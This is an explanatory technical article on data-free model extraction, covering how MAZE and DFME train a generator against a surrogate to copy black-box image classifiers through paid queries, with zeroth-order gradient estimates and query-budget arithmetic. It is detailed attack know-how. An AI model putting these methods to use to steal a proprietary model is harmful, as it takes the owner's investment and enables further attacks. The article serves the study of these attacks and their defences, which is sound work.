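# Adversarial query generation for extracting black-box models, and the stability of its training

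## Model extraction without data

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by using its answers to queries. Cloud companies charge customers per query to send a model an input, such as a photograph, and receive a prediction. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay on the company's servers. Anyone who collects enough inputs and answers can train a second model on them that behaves roughly like the first, but outsiders often lack suitable inputs. Adversarial query generation uses a neural network to create these inputs, and trains that network against the copy. Early research on the method used small image classifiers.

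The model under attack is the *victim*. It is a black box, which means an outsider can query it but can't see its weights or its gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The attacker's copy is the *surrogate*. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "target" and "substitute" instead, and other papers use "teacher" and "student" or call the copy a "clone".

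*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) breaks an extraction attack into two steps. The attacker first sends inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to the victim $V$ and records each answer $V(x_i)$. The attacker then trains the surrogate $S$ on the pairs $(x_i, V(x_i))$ by ordinary supervised learning. The *query budget* is the maximum number of inputs that the victim may label. Since services typically charge by the query, it is also a rough measure of the attack's cost.

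How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the victim model returns. A *hard label* is only the name of the top class. A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, such as 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out a finer scale, from the bare label through the scores of the top few classes to the *logits*, the raw numbers that a classifier's last step (the softmax) turns into probabilities. An attacker should generally do better with more detailed output.

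### Accuracy, fidelity and motive

A copy can be good in two senses, and Jagielski and colleagues keep them apart. *Accuracy* is how often the surrogate is right on the victim's task. *Fidelity* is how often it gives the victim's answer, errors included:

$$\text{accuracy}=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\arg\max_i S_i(x)=y\big],\qquad \text{fidelity}=\Pr_{x}\big[\arg\max_i S_i(x)=\arg\max_i V_i(x)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the true label of $x$, and $S_i(x)$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to class $i$. If the victim labels an image of a frog "bird", the surrogate gains accuracy by answering "frog" but fidelity by answering "bird". The two measures would be equal if the victim labeled every input correctly.

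Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates on one victim's answers, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and varied only the sources of randomness in training. With different random seeds, the surrogates reached 93.4% fidelity on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples (images slightly altered to cause a wrong answer), and 60.2% on random pixels. So a surrogate may copy its victim much more closely on ordinary images than on other inputs. The headline numbers in the data-free literature are mostly accuracies on ordinary test images.

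Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on why someone wants the copy. A thief wants to avoid much of the expense of collecting data, choosing a design and training a model, so accuracy matters and the victim's mistakes are of no use. Fidelity matters more when the copy is for reconnaissance, as a tool for further attacks. The attacker can read the surrogate's weights and use them to craft adversarial examples that often fool the victim as well, or to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) adds the recovery of training data to the list of attacks that extraction makes possible.

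The commercial motive for model extraction has recently led to a public dispute over language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. A later advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies and identifies the benefits as shorter development and lower training costs. The campaigns Anthropic describes relied on carefully written prompts, so they are evidence of the motive but have little bearing on extraction with synthetic images.

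### Distillation

Training one model on another's outputs is an ordinary technique called *knowledge distillation*. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, trace it to Buciluǎ and colleagues, who used it in 2006 to compress a large group of models into a single network. It is still usually used to make a small model that does nearly what a large one does.

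The procedure is short. A trained *teacher* and an untrained *student* receive the same batch of images and return probabilities $t$ and $s$. The student's weights then move so as to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,s)=\sum_i t_i\log\frac{t_i}{s_i},$$

which is zero when the two lists of probabilities match. The small entries in $t$ do much of the teaching. A cat picture that scores 0.2 for "dog" and almost nothing for "truck" carries information about which classes resemble each other, and a hard label throws that away. Confident teachers put nearly everything on one class, though, so Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015 to divide the logits $v_i$ by a *temperature* $\tau>1$ before the softmax, giving $t_i=e^{v_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}$. This flattens the probabilities and makes the small ones large enough to learn from.

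Extraction is distillation by an outsider. A model's owner can usually distil it with the original training images, but an outsider lacks them and has to query the model with other inputs.

### Why the choice of queries matters

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured how well other inputs can replace the missing training set. They used two victim models, one trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and one on SVHN, a benchmark of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They queried each victim with at most 50,000 distinct images from various datasets and trained a surrogate on the soft labels by distillation, trying four temperatures and two learning-rate schedules. As a control, they also queried the victims with random pixels. Each entry below is the surrogate's accuracy on the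 victim's own test set, where guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%.

| Inputs sent to the victim | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5% accurate) | SVHN victim (96.2% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Own dataset, five of the ten classes only | not tried | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 93.5% | not tried |
| The other victim's dataset | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits, grey) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
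| Random pixels | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The choice of queries matters much less for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a surrogate learns to read digits about as well from pictures of frogs and trucks as from digits, and it reaches 84% accuracy with plain noise. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate gets worse as the queries get less like the original photographs, and it learns nothing from noise. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. They also blended CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel with SVHN or MNIST images, and accuracy fell as the CIFAR-10 share shrank.

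The 93.5% for CIFAR-100 should be read with caution because both CIFAR datasets are subsets of a larger collection, TinyImages. An attacker would be lucky to find data so similar to a private dataset. The training behind the figure was also well tuned. Kariyappa and colleagues used the same two datasets with different networks and a single training recipe, and their copy reached 82.56% accuracy, compared with the victim's 92.26%.

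Other experiments also show that a student model is generally less accurate when the images used for distillation are less like the teacher's training data. In *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher with 95.5% accuracy. The student reached 93.9% with the original images, 91.2% with a related photo collection, 44.5% with street scenes and 10.1% with noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, street scenes gave only 13.3%.

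Micaelli and Storkey offer a reason why random noise makes poor queries. They fed 1,000 images of random pixels to each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the networks classified most of them as birds or frogs. A surrogate trained only on such answers gets almost no information about the other eight classes. Good queries have to fall near the *decision boundaries*, the surfaces in the space of all possible images where a classifier's top answer changes. These boundaries seem to be crowded near real photographs and sparse among images of noise.

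Queries that stay close to a few real images can also work poorly. Kariyappa and colleagues tested an older attack that starts from 100 real examples and perturbs them to make more. It reached 25.11% on CIFAR-10 and 17.16% on SVHN, where they got 77.68% with noise. They attribute the SVHN result to queries that stay too similar to the initial 100 examples.

Keeping training data private may protect a model if its task is hard. Micaelli and Storkey point out that the datasets owners hold back tend to be the hardest to imitate, such as medical images or Google's JFT-300, which has 300 million pictures in more than 18,000 classes. If the CIFAR-10 column is a guide, an attacker without similar data would get a poor copy. A model for an easy task would not have this protection. Truong and colleagues suggest that for a hard task, a good substitute dataset might cost an attacker nearly as much as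 training a model from scratch. This is a conjecture, since they priced neither, and two public benchmarks are weak evidence about hospital scans. But having the right images clearly helps an attacker a great deal. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels, and 4,000 queries were enough to train a surrogate with 93.29% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.75%. The attacker's training method also learned from the images it did not send to the victim.

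### From distillation to attack

The idea that removed the need for images came from the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to produce realistic pictures. In a GAN, a generator network turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator network receives real and generated images and estimates which are which. Their losses (the quantities that training pushes down) are opposed, so a change that helps one network hurts the other. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator, keeping the other network fixed each time. The generator's updates use gradients that run back through the discriminator into the generator's weights. If the two networks stay balanced during training, the generated pictures become hard to tell from real ones. They often become unbalanced, and Fang and colleagues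 name unstable training and *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image, as known problems of GANs.

A GAN needs real images to train on, so it cannot directly supply images to an extractor that has none. Early work on distillation without data tried other criteria, such as training a generator to make images that the teacher classifies with high confidence. Fang and colleagues object that this criterion depends only on the teacher, so the images cannot adapt to what the student has yet to learn.

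Micaelli and Storkey changed the criterion to disagreement. Their generator searches for images on which teacher and student give different answers, the student trains to match the teacher on those images, and the two steps repeat without any real images. With a CIFAR-10 teacher of 94.73% accuracy, a student with about a tenth as many weights reached 83.69%, compared with 91.04% when the same small network was trained on the real labelled images. On SVHN, the student reached 94.06%, close to the 95.88% from distillation with all 73,000 training images. The generated images soon became fine-grained patterns that meant little to a human viewer.

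"Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching" also measures fidelity, by altering real test images step by step until the student's answer changes and comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities along the way. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 0.22 for the student trained without data and 0.68 for a student distilled on real images. The data-free student was therefore the closer copy at its own decision boundaries, despite its lower accuracy. This would matter to a reconnaissance attacker, because adversarial examples lie near those boundaries.

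Later in 2019, Fang and colleagues published a version of the same adversarial method with a different measure of disagreement. Their CIFAR-10 student reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for a student trained with the original images. Their student was much larger than Micaelli and Storkey's, so the two results can't be used to rank the methods. They also applied the method to labelling every pixel in a street scene, and on one of two benchmarks their student matched the score of one trained with the original data.

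This work was meant for model compression, where someone has a model but not its training data. Both methods update the generator using exact gradients computed through the teacher, which requires the teacher's weights. An attacker doesn't have the weights of a black-box victim, so in 2020 two groups estimated the gradient from the victim's outputs alone. Kariyappa and colleagues introduced MAZE in May, and Truong and colleagues introduced DFME (data-free model extraction) in November, describing the two projects as concurrent. Both attacks assume that the victim returns soft labels.

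MAZE produced a CIFAR-10 surrogate with 89.85% accuracy from a victim with 92.26%, on a budget of 30 million queries, though Truong and colleagues, who did not have the code, could not reproduce the result. DFME reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 from a victim with 95.5%, using 20 million queries, and 95.2% on SVHN using 2 million. Querying with noise had given only 10% on CIFAR-10, so the generator was clearly finding more useful inputs. However, DFME's query budget for CIFAR-10 was 5,000 times what Jagielski and colleagues had needed when they had the right images, and its surrogate was less accurate than theirs.

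## The game between generator and surrogate

MAZE and DFME differ in many details, but both train two networks against each other on a single quantity. Truong and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(V(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Micaelli and Storkey use 100 of them. The generator $G$ turns $z$ into an image $G(z)$, which the victim $V$ and the surrogate $S$ each classify. $\mathcal L$ is the *disagreement loss*, a number that is zero when the two outputs match and grows as they differ more. MAZE uses the KL divergence, while DFME adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits. $\mathbb E$ is the average over all possible $z$, which an attacker approximates with a batch of 128 or 256.

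Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise this average and the surrogate's weights to lower it, while the victim stays fixed. The game is zero-sum because one network's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Solving the formula exactly would require finding, for every possible surrogate, the generator that exposes the most disagreement, and then choosing the surrogate with the least disagreement in its worst case. Nobody can compute this, so attacks instead alternate between the two networks, taking a few gradient steps on each at a time, as in GAN training. Such methods were still central to data-free extraction when Wang and Luan surveyed the field in 2026.

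### One round of MAZE

The attack starts with random weights in both networks and an empty store of past queries. With Kariyappa and colleagues' default settings, each round then runs as follows.

1. The attacker draws 128 noise vectors, and the generator turns them into 128 images. For a CIFAR-10 victim, an image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers.
2. The attacker sends these images to the victim along with ten slightly altered copies of each. Differences between the answers give a rough gradient of the disagreement with respect to the image (the method of forward differences, which the next section explains). Backpropagation carries this estimate through the generator, whose weights take one step towards more disagreement.
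3. The attacker freezes the generator, draws 128 new noise vectors and queries the victim with the resulting images. The surrogate takes one step towards the victim's answers, and the images and answers go into the store. This happens five times, with new noise each time.
4. The surrogate takes ten more steps on batches from the store, to limit forgetting. These steps cost no queries.
5. The attacker subtracts the round's queries from the budget and starts again, until the budget runs out.

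Only the generator's update needs an estimated gradient. The victim's output for an image doesn't depend on the surrogate's weights, so it is a fixed label in steps 3 and 4, and training the surrogate is ordinary distillation.

Micaelli and Storkey's earlier version of the game has the same structure, but it trains the student for ten steps on one batch of images before updating the generator again. In MAZE, each of the five steps uses new images, so the attacker must query the target model each time. The surrogate reuses old images only during replay, but replay makes up two thirds of its training steps.

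A toy experiment by Micaelli and Storkey shows where the queries tend to go. They used two small networks and a problem with three classes of points in a plane. They dropped the generator and moved a set of query points directly, each in the direction that increased disagreement between the student and the teacher. The points started far from the real data and mostly travelled along the decision boundaries, where the student was most often wrong. Once the student's boundaries matched the teacher's, some points drifted away and reached two isolated pockets of other classes that the student had not yet learned. After a few steps, the two networks' boundaries looked the same.

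The inputs in their image experiments have 3,072 dimensions, too many to draw, but one measurement is consistent with this picture. On the generator's images, the teacher gave its top class an average probability of about 0.8, while the student gave its top class only about 0.3. Micaelli and Storkey infer that these images lay close to the student's decision boundaries.

### How the game differs from a GAN

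An ordinary GAN has a similar objective:

$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

where $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. The first term averages over real images, whose distribution is $p_{\text{data}}$. Extraction has no such term, so its generator has no fixed distribution to imitate. *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) draws the same contrast: GAN training looks for realistic samples, while adversarial distillation looks for abnormal ones that the student has trouble matching.

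The surrogate and victim together act as the discriminator. A GAN's discriminator scores an image by how real it looks, whereas this pair scores it by how much their outputs differ. The victim is frozen, so an image's score can change only when the surrogate is updated.

Truong and colleagues describe the generator's target as a moving one. In a GAN, $p_{\text{data}}$ stays fixed throughout training. Here, the most useful images are those the current surrogate gets wrong, and each surrogate update makes some of them useless. A generator that was excellent a thousand rounds ago may now produce only images the surrogate has already learned.

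An extractor also keeps the surrogate and has little use for the finished generator, whereas people usually train a GAN for its generator and discard the discriminator. Fang and colleagues froze the generator left over from a full run on street scenes and used it to train a new student. This student scored 0.460 on mean intersection over union (a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.535 for the student trained against the generator as it changed. The frozen generator still beat unrelated photographs, which gave 0.406. This is only a single comparison, but it suggests that the final generator retains much of what it learned during the game, and that the original student also learned from images that only earlier versions produced.

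### What agreement guarantees

Suppose the surrogate matches the victim on every image the generator can produce. The loss is then zero for every $z$. With the KL divergence, the gradient is zero too, because the divergence is smooth and can't go below zero, so any image where it equals zero is a minimum. The generator then gets no training signal, even if the two models disagree on images only a short distance away. A loss built from absolute differences has a sharp, V-shaped minimum instead, so a small step in the right direction can still increase the loss, although disagreement further away remains undetected.

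In practice, training problems start before the student and teacher agree perfectly. Fang and colleagues warn that the gradients of the KL divergence decay as the student converges, which leaves "a dying minmax game" in which the generator stops learning. They therefore use the mean absolute error.

Fang and colleagues also claim that training ideally reaches a balance where the student has learned all hard samples and the generator can't produce images that distinguish the two models, which makes the student functionally identical to the teacher. This is correct for an ideal generator. If $G$ could be any function, the best $G$ would output whichever image caused the most disagreement. A maximum disagreement of zero would then mean that the two models were the same everywhere.

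Real generators are far from this ideal. The one in MAZE has three convolutional layers and learns by making small changes to its current weights. If its input is 100 random numbers, its outputs at any given moment form a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside a space of 3,072. A photograph of a frog will almost certainly lie off that surface, so two networks can agree everywhere on the surface and still label the photograph differently. If the generator fails to find disagreement, the surrogate may be good, or the generator may be bad at searching.

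Fang and colleagues have a second argument, which does not need a perfect generator. Let $\mathcal D^*$ be the average disagreement over all possible images, weighted equally, and let $\mathcal D^h$ be the average over images from a generator that always produces hard ones, meaning images with more disagreement than usual. Then

$$\mathcal D^h>\mathcal D^*,$$

so pushing down $\mathcal D^h$ pushes down an upper bound on $\mathcal D^*$.

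The inequality depends on the images being hard. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the adversarial training to keep the images hard. But the condition is most likely to fail near the end of training, when the generator is running out of hard images and the bound would be most useful.

A worse problem is that $\mathcal D^*$ is the wrong quantity. An attacker cares about disagreement on the victim's own kind of data, and neither $\mathcal D^h$ nor $\mathcal D^*$ puts a useful limit on that. Nearly all possible images are noise, so a surrogate could have a very low $\mathcal D^*$ by matching the victim on noise alone. Truong and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 surrogate, which did no better than guessing on real photographs, may have come close to doing so.

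So the game does not guarantee that the surrogate will perform well on real test images. It often works anyway. Micaelli and Storkey consider two reasons why it might have failed.

They first worry that the generator could drift into the huge region of images unlike the teacher's training data, where the teacher's outputs might be unrelated to the task. They reply that the teacher is too predictable there, as its outputs on random noise suggest. The student soon learns to copy those outputs, and the search for disagreement should then tend to lead the generator towards real images, where decision boundaries seem to be denser. This pull is a by-product of how trained classifiers behave, since the objective includes no term for resemblance to real images.

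The other worry is that the generator could produce endless adversarial examples. Micaelli and Storkey observe that it does produce such images, but argue that this is less harmful than it sounds. They cite 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who isolated the features that adversarial examples exploit and trained classifiers on them. Those classifiers did well on real data, so patterns that mean nothing to a person can contain much of the information a network needs for the task.

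Both replies are plausible, but neither is a proof, and how well agreement carries over depends on the victim. Random noise is the simplest test because it involves no generator. Micaelli and Storkey found in preliminary experiments that a simple student could reach 90% accuracy on MNIST after learning only to match a teacher on random noise. Noise also worked fairly well on SVHN but failed on CIFAR-10. Generators might fail in the same way on some harder task.

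An attacker would also struggle to notice when the generator gets stuck, because the disagreement loss falls both then and when the surrogate improves. Kariyappa and colleagues assume a test set of real labelled images, which they use only to report accuracy, but a real attacker without data would not have one.

### What 30 million queries buy

The cost of a MAZE round follows from the steps above. Let $B$ be the batch size, $N_G$ the number of generator steps, $N_C$ the number of surrogate steps on new images ("C" is for "clone"), and $m$ the number of altered copies per image. Each generator step needs the victim's answer to every image and to its $m$ copies, and each surrogate step needs one answer per image:

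$$\text{queries per round}=B\,\big(N_G(m+1)+N_C\big)$$

With $B=128$, $N_G=1$, $N_C=5$ and $m=10$, each round uses $128\times(11+5)=2{,}048$ queries, so a budget of 30 million allows about 14,650 rounds. The generator takes one step per round, while the surrogate takes a total of about 73,000 steps on new images and 146,000 on stored ones.

Most of the money goes to the generator. Its single step uses 1,408 of the 2,048 queries, and the algorithm doesn't add the answers to the surrogate's training data. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the share of queries that train the surrogate directly, which in MAZE's notation is

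$$r=\frac{N_C}{N_C+(m+1)N_G}.$$

MAZE's settings give a share of 31%. DFME also takes one generator step and five surrogate steps, but with $m=1$ its share is 71%. The table compares the two methods on their CIFAR-10 budgets. The middle row is a calculation, not an experimental result.

| Setting | Queries per round | Share training the surrogate | Rounds | New images for the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
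| MAZE, 30 million queries | 2,048 | 31% | 14,650 | 9.4 million |
| MAZE with two generator steps | 3,456 | 19% | 8,680 | 5.6 million |
| DFME, 20 million queries | 1,792 | 71% | 11,160 | 14.3 million |

DFME's surrogate thus gets about 1.5 times as many new images as MAZE's, with two thirds of the query budget, but its generator gets a much cruder gradient. An attacker with a fixed budget can't simply train the generator harder, because with $m=10$ (the middle row), one extra generator step uses as many queries as eleven surrogate steps.

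### Balancing the two networks

The early methods all give the surrogate more steps than the generator, including those with free access to the teacher's gradients, so saving queries isn't the only reason to limit the generator's steps. Micaelli and Storkey use ten surrogate steps for each generator step, and Fang and colleagues use five. Micaelli and Storkey explain that the extra steps give the surrogate time to match the teacher on the current images, which pushes the generator to explore elsewhere in the next round.

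If the generator gets too much training, the surrogate, or student, can't keep up. According to Fang and colleagues, when the student learns much more slowly than the generator, the generator drifts towards "abnormal" images on which teacher and student give extremely different answers, and the student's training data changes drastically from one round to the next. *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) similarly warns that, for text, maximising the divergence between teacher and student can produce degenerate samples that are useless for teaching. Its method first trains the generator on ordinary text from outside the task, then trains the student on a mixture of that text and generated samples.

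Fang and colleagues' remedy is a brake. They replace the generator's loss $-\mathcal L$ with $-\log(1+\mathcal L)$, whose gradient is

$$-\frac{\nabla\mathcal L}{1+\mathcal L}.$$

When the disagreement $\mathcal L$ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the generator's gradient barely changes. When $\mathcal L$ reaches 9, the gradient is a tenth of what it would be under the plain loss, which gives the student time to catch up. They recommend this for labelling every pixel of an image. For ordinary classification they prefer the plain loss, because a classification batch contains too few answers to estimate the disagreement reliably.

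Too little generator training causes a different failure. The surrogate keeps training on images where it already matches the black-box model, which wastes queries. As the disagreement between the two models shrinks, it also weakens the gradient that the generator needs to find new images. This problem is well known in GANs, where a discriminator that becomes too strong leaves the generator with vanishing gradients. Fang and colleagues also point out that generated samples aren't guaranteed to be useful, and that too many student steps per round produce "an extraordinarily biased student model". They report that five steps keep training stable, but they don't give accuracies for other values.

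The choice of loss can also shift the balance between the generator and the student. Micaelli and Storkey use the KL divergence in the direction $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V\,\|\,S)$, which heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to a class to which the teacher assigns high probability. The student therefore learns to spread its probability over many classes, which makes it harder for the generator to find images with a very large loss. When they reversed the direction, the student's accuracy dropped significantly.

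Few studies have measured the effect of the step ratio. The most direct measurement is in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025), which varied how many steps the generator takes to adapt to the current surrogates in each round. On CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries, one step gave a final accuracy of 81.00%, two gave 85.24% and five gave 83.22%. These results are consistent with harm from both too few and too many steps. However, the ranking of two steps over five is weak evidence, because the accuracy curves over the whole attack differed very little and a surrogate's accuracy can swing by more than these gaps during a run. The generator also trains without querying the victim, so extra generator steps don't use up the query budget as they do in MAZE.

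To depend less on any one generator, Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CaBaGE*, split each batch among several. They also train the generators for more iterations than earlier work did. They reason that a lone generator is the surrogate's only source of data, so its mistakes degrade everything the surrogate learns from.

It is unclear how carefully an attacker has to tune these settings. Micaelli and Storkey found that they could halve or double most of theirs without affecting the student's accuracy, but Truong and colleagues say their preliminary experiments suggest that extraction accuracy can be sensitive to such choices. Micaelli and Storkey's results may have been less sensitive because they had exact gradients through the teacher.

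## Getting a gradient from a black-box victim

The generator in MAZE and DFME learns from a gradient that passes through the victim, and a black box doesn't provide one. The chain rule shows exactly which part is missing. Let $\theta_G$ be the generator's weights and $x=G(z)$ an image it produces. The weights affect the disagreement loss $\mathcal L$ only by changing the image, so

$$\nabla_{\theta_G}\mathcal L=\Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta_G}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x\mathcal L .$$

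The attacker owns the generator and can compute $\partial x/\partial\theta_G$, the effect of each weight on each pixel, by ordinary backpropagation. The gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x\mathcal L$, is harder, because altering a pixel alters both models' outputs:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L=\Big(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial S}+\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial V}.$$

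The attacker can compute every term here except $\partial V/\partial x$, the derivative of the victim's output with respect to its input. The surrogate's update doesn't need this term because it treats the victim's output as a fixed label.

Dropping the missing term and using only the surrogate's half may fail early in training. Fang and colleagues call the teacher's gradient "indispensable" at that stage, because a student with random weights gives no information about which images are hard. Later attacks avoid this problem with a second surrogate, but MAZE and DFME estimate the gradient from the victim's answers.

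### Estimating a slope from two answers

Write $f(x)$ for the disagreement on image $x$. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 in the space of images, and nudges the image a small distance $\epsilon$ along it. For a smooth function,

$$f(x+\epsilon u)\approx f(x)+\epsilon\,u^{\top}\nabla f(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f(x+\epsilon u)-f(x)}{\epsilon}\approx u^{\top}\nabla f(x).$$

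Two queries thus approximate the slope of the disagreement along $u$. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) bounds the error of this approximation by $K\epsilon/2$, where $K$ limits how quickly the gradient changes from point to point. A small step therefore keeps the error small, and both attacks use $\epsilon=0.001$.

A slope is a single number, and the generator needs a vector with one entry per pixel value. Multiplying the slope by $u$ gives a vector, $uu^{\top}\nabla f(x)$. If an image has $d$ values, the squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages $1/d$ and the products of different coordinates average zero. The vector therefore averages $\nabla f(x)/d$, and multiplying by $d$ corrects the size. With $m$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_m$, the estimate is

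$$\widehat\nabla f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{f(x+\epsilon u_i)-f(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

This method, called forward differences, is a *zeroth-order gradient estimate*, meaning that it uses only the values of a function. It takes $m+1$ queries per image. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, note that it depends on soft labels. A nudge of 0.001 rarely changes the top class, so a hard label would usually give no information about the slope.

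Perturbing each pixel value separately gives a more accurate gradient estimate, but it takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 787,000 for a batch of 256. DFME's budget of 20 million queries would cover 25 generator steps and leave almost no queries for training the surrogate. With random directions, the attacker can choose $m$ freely, regardless of image size.

The attacker could also estimate the gradient by perturbing the generator's weights rather than the image. Kariyappa and colleagues found this impractical, because a generator can have millions of weights and the number of queries needed grows with the number of values being estimated. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so they estimate $\nabla_x\mathcal L$ instead.

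Truong and colleagues do the same, but they nudge the values that go into the generator's final hyperbolic tangent instead of the finished image. This function squeezes every pixel value into the range from −1 to 1, so every query stays in range. Nudging the finished image could push a pixel outside that range, and the victim might reject the query.

### How rough the estimate is

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how well they align: 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With one random direction, the squared cosine averages $1/d$, for the same reason as before. With $m$ directions at right angles to each other, Cheng, Wu and Zhu's analysis gives an average of $m/d$. A few random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles anyway, so the typical cosine is about

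$$\sqrt{m/d}.$$

For CIFAR-10 that is 0.018 with $m=1$ and 0.057 with $m=10$. Both estimates are nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

A smaller $\epsilon$ wouldn't help. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that even with the exact slope along one random direction, the variance of the estimate is $(d-1)$ times the squared length of the true gradient. For CIFAR-10, the estimate is typically about 55 times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of that length is noise.

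Larger images make the problem worse. *QEBA* (2020), a method for finding adversarial examples, reports an expected cosine of only about 0.02 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, even with 100 directions. By the formula above, an attacker would need 49 directions on such images to match one direction on CIFAR-10.

### Why one direction can be enough

Truong and colleagues nevertheless found that DFME works with a single direction. They measured how many queries it needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different values of $m$. In the table below, only the total query counts come from their experiment, and the rest follows from the formulas for the cosine and the surrogate's share of queries.

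| Directions $m$ | Typical cosine | Surrogate's share of queries | Queries to reach 85% | Of these, used to train the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 71% | 10.04 million | 7.2 million |
| 3 | 0.031 | 56% | 10.02 million | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 0.040 | 45% | 16.33 million | 7.4 million |
| 8 | 0.051 | 36% | 13.80 million | 4.9 million |
| 10 | 0.057 | 31% | 20.00 million | 6.3 million |

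Going from one direction to ten doubled the total number of queries, probably because the better gradients took many more queries to estimate but saved few images. The last column shows that the surrogate needed roughly 5 to 7 million labelled images whatever the value of $m$, with no steady trend. The individual figures are noisy, since five directions needed more queries than eight. Truong and colleagues also report that $m=10$ reached an accuracy comparable to the other settings by the end of the budget.

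A second experiment shows what the generator gets from such a poor estimate. Truong and colleagues kept $m=1$ but flipped the sign of each estimate with probability one half. The surrogate never got past 20% accuracy. The flipped estimates were as long as the originals and lay along the same lines, but they no longer favoured the uphill direction. An unflipped estimate $\widehat\nabla f$ from one direction always does, apart from the small error due to the step size, because

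$$\widehat\nabla f(x)^{\top}\nabla f(x)=d\,\big(u^{\top}\nabla f(x)\big)^2\ge 0 .$$

Each estimate therefore has a small component that increases disagreement and a large random component. Averaging over many images tends to cancel the random components and preserve the useful ones. If every image had the same gradient, averaging about 3,000 estimates, or 12 batches of 256, would make the signal as large as the noise. Averaging helps less in practice because gradients differ between images and the surrogate keeps changing, but DFME's generator takes about 11,000 steps on its CIFAR-10 budget, which provides many estimates to average. The generator also uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the excessive length of the estimates should do little harm.

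Theory gives some support for using few directions. Cheng, Wu and Zhu analyze smooth convex functions, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. For these functions, doubling the number of directions per step halves the number of steps required, so the bound on total queries stays the same. The extraction game is neither convex nor fixed, so this result is only a guide, but it suggests that using more queries per gradient is not automatically better.

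Truong and colleagues offer another explanation. Early in training, the surrogate is so poor that even a badly trained generator finds images the surrogate gets wrong, so precise gradients would be wasted. They also suggest that an attacker could first train a rough surrogate on whatever real images are available, then improve it with DFME.

### MAZE's different result

According to Truong and colleagues, MAZE couldn't learn CIFAR-10 with very few directions, such as $m=1$. Kariyappa and colleagues report a milder effect in their own appendix. They tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions on four victims, with reduced budgets to make any differences visible. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, accuracy rose when they cut the number of directions from 20 to 10 and fell when they cut it further. On GTSRB, a benchmark of traffic-sign photographs, five directions worked better than 20, but one was worse.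 On the easier Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, fewer directions gave better surrogates. With 30 million queries, the choice hardly mattered.

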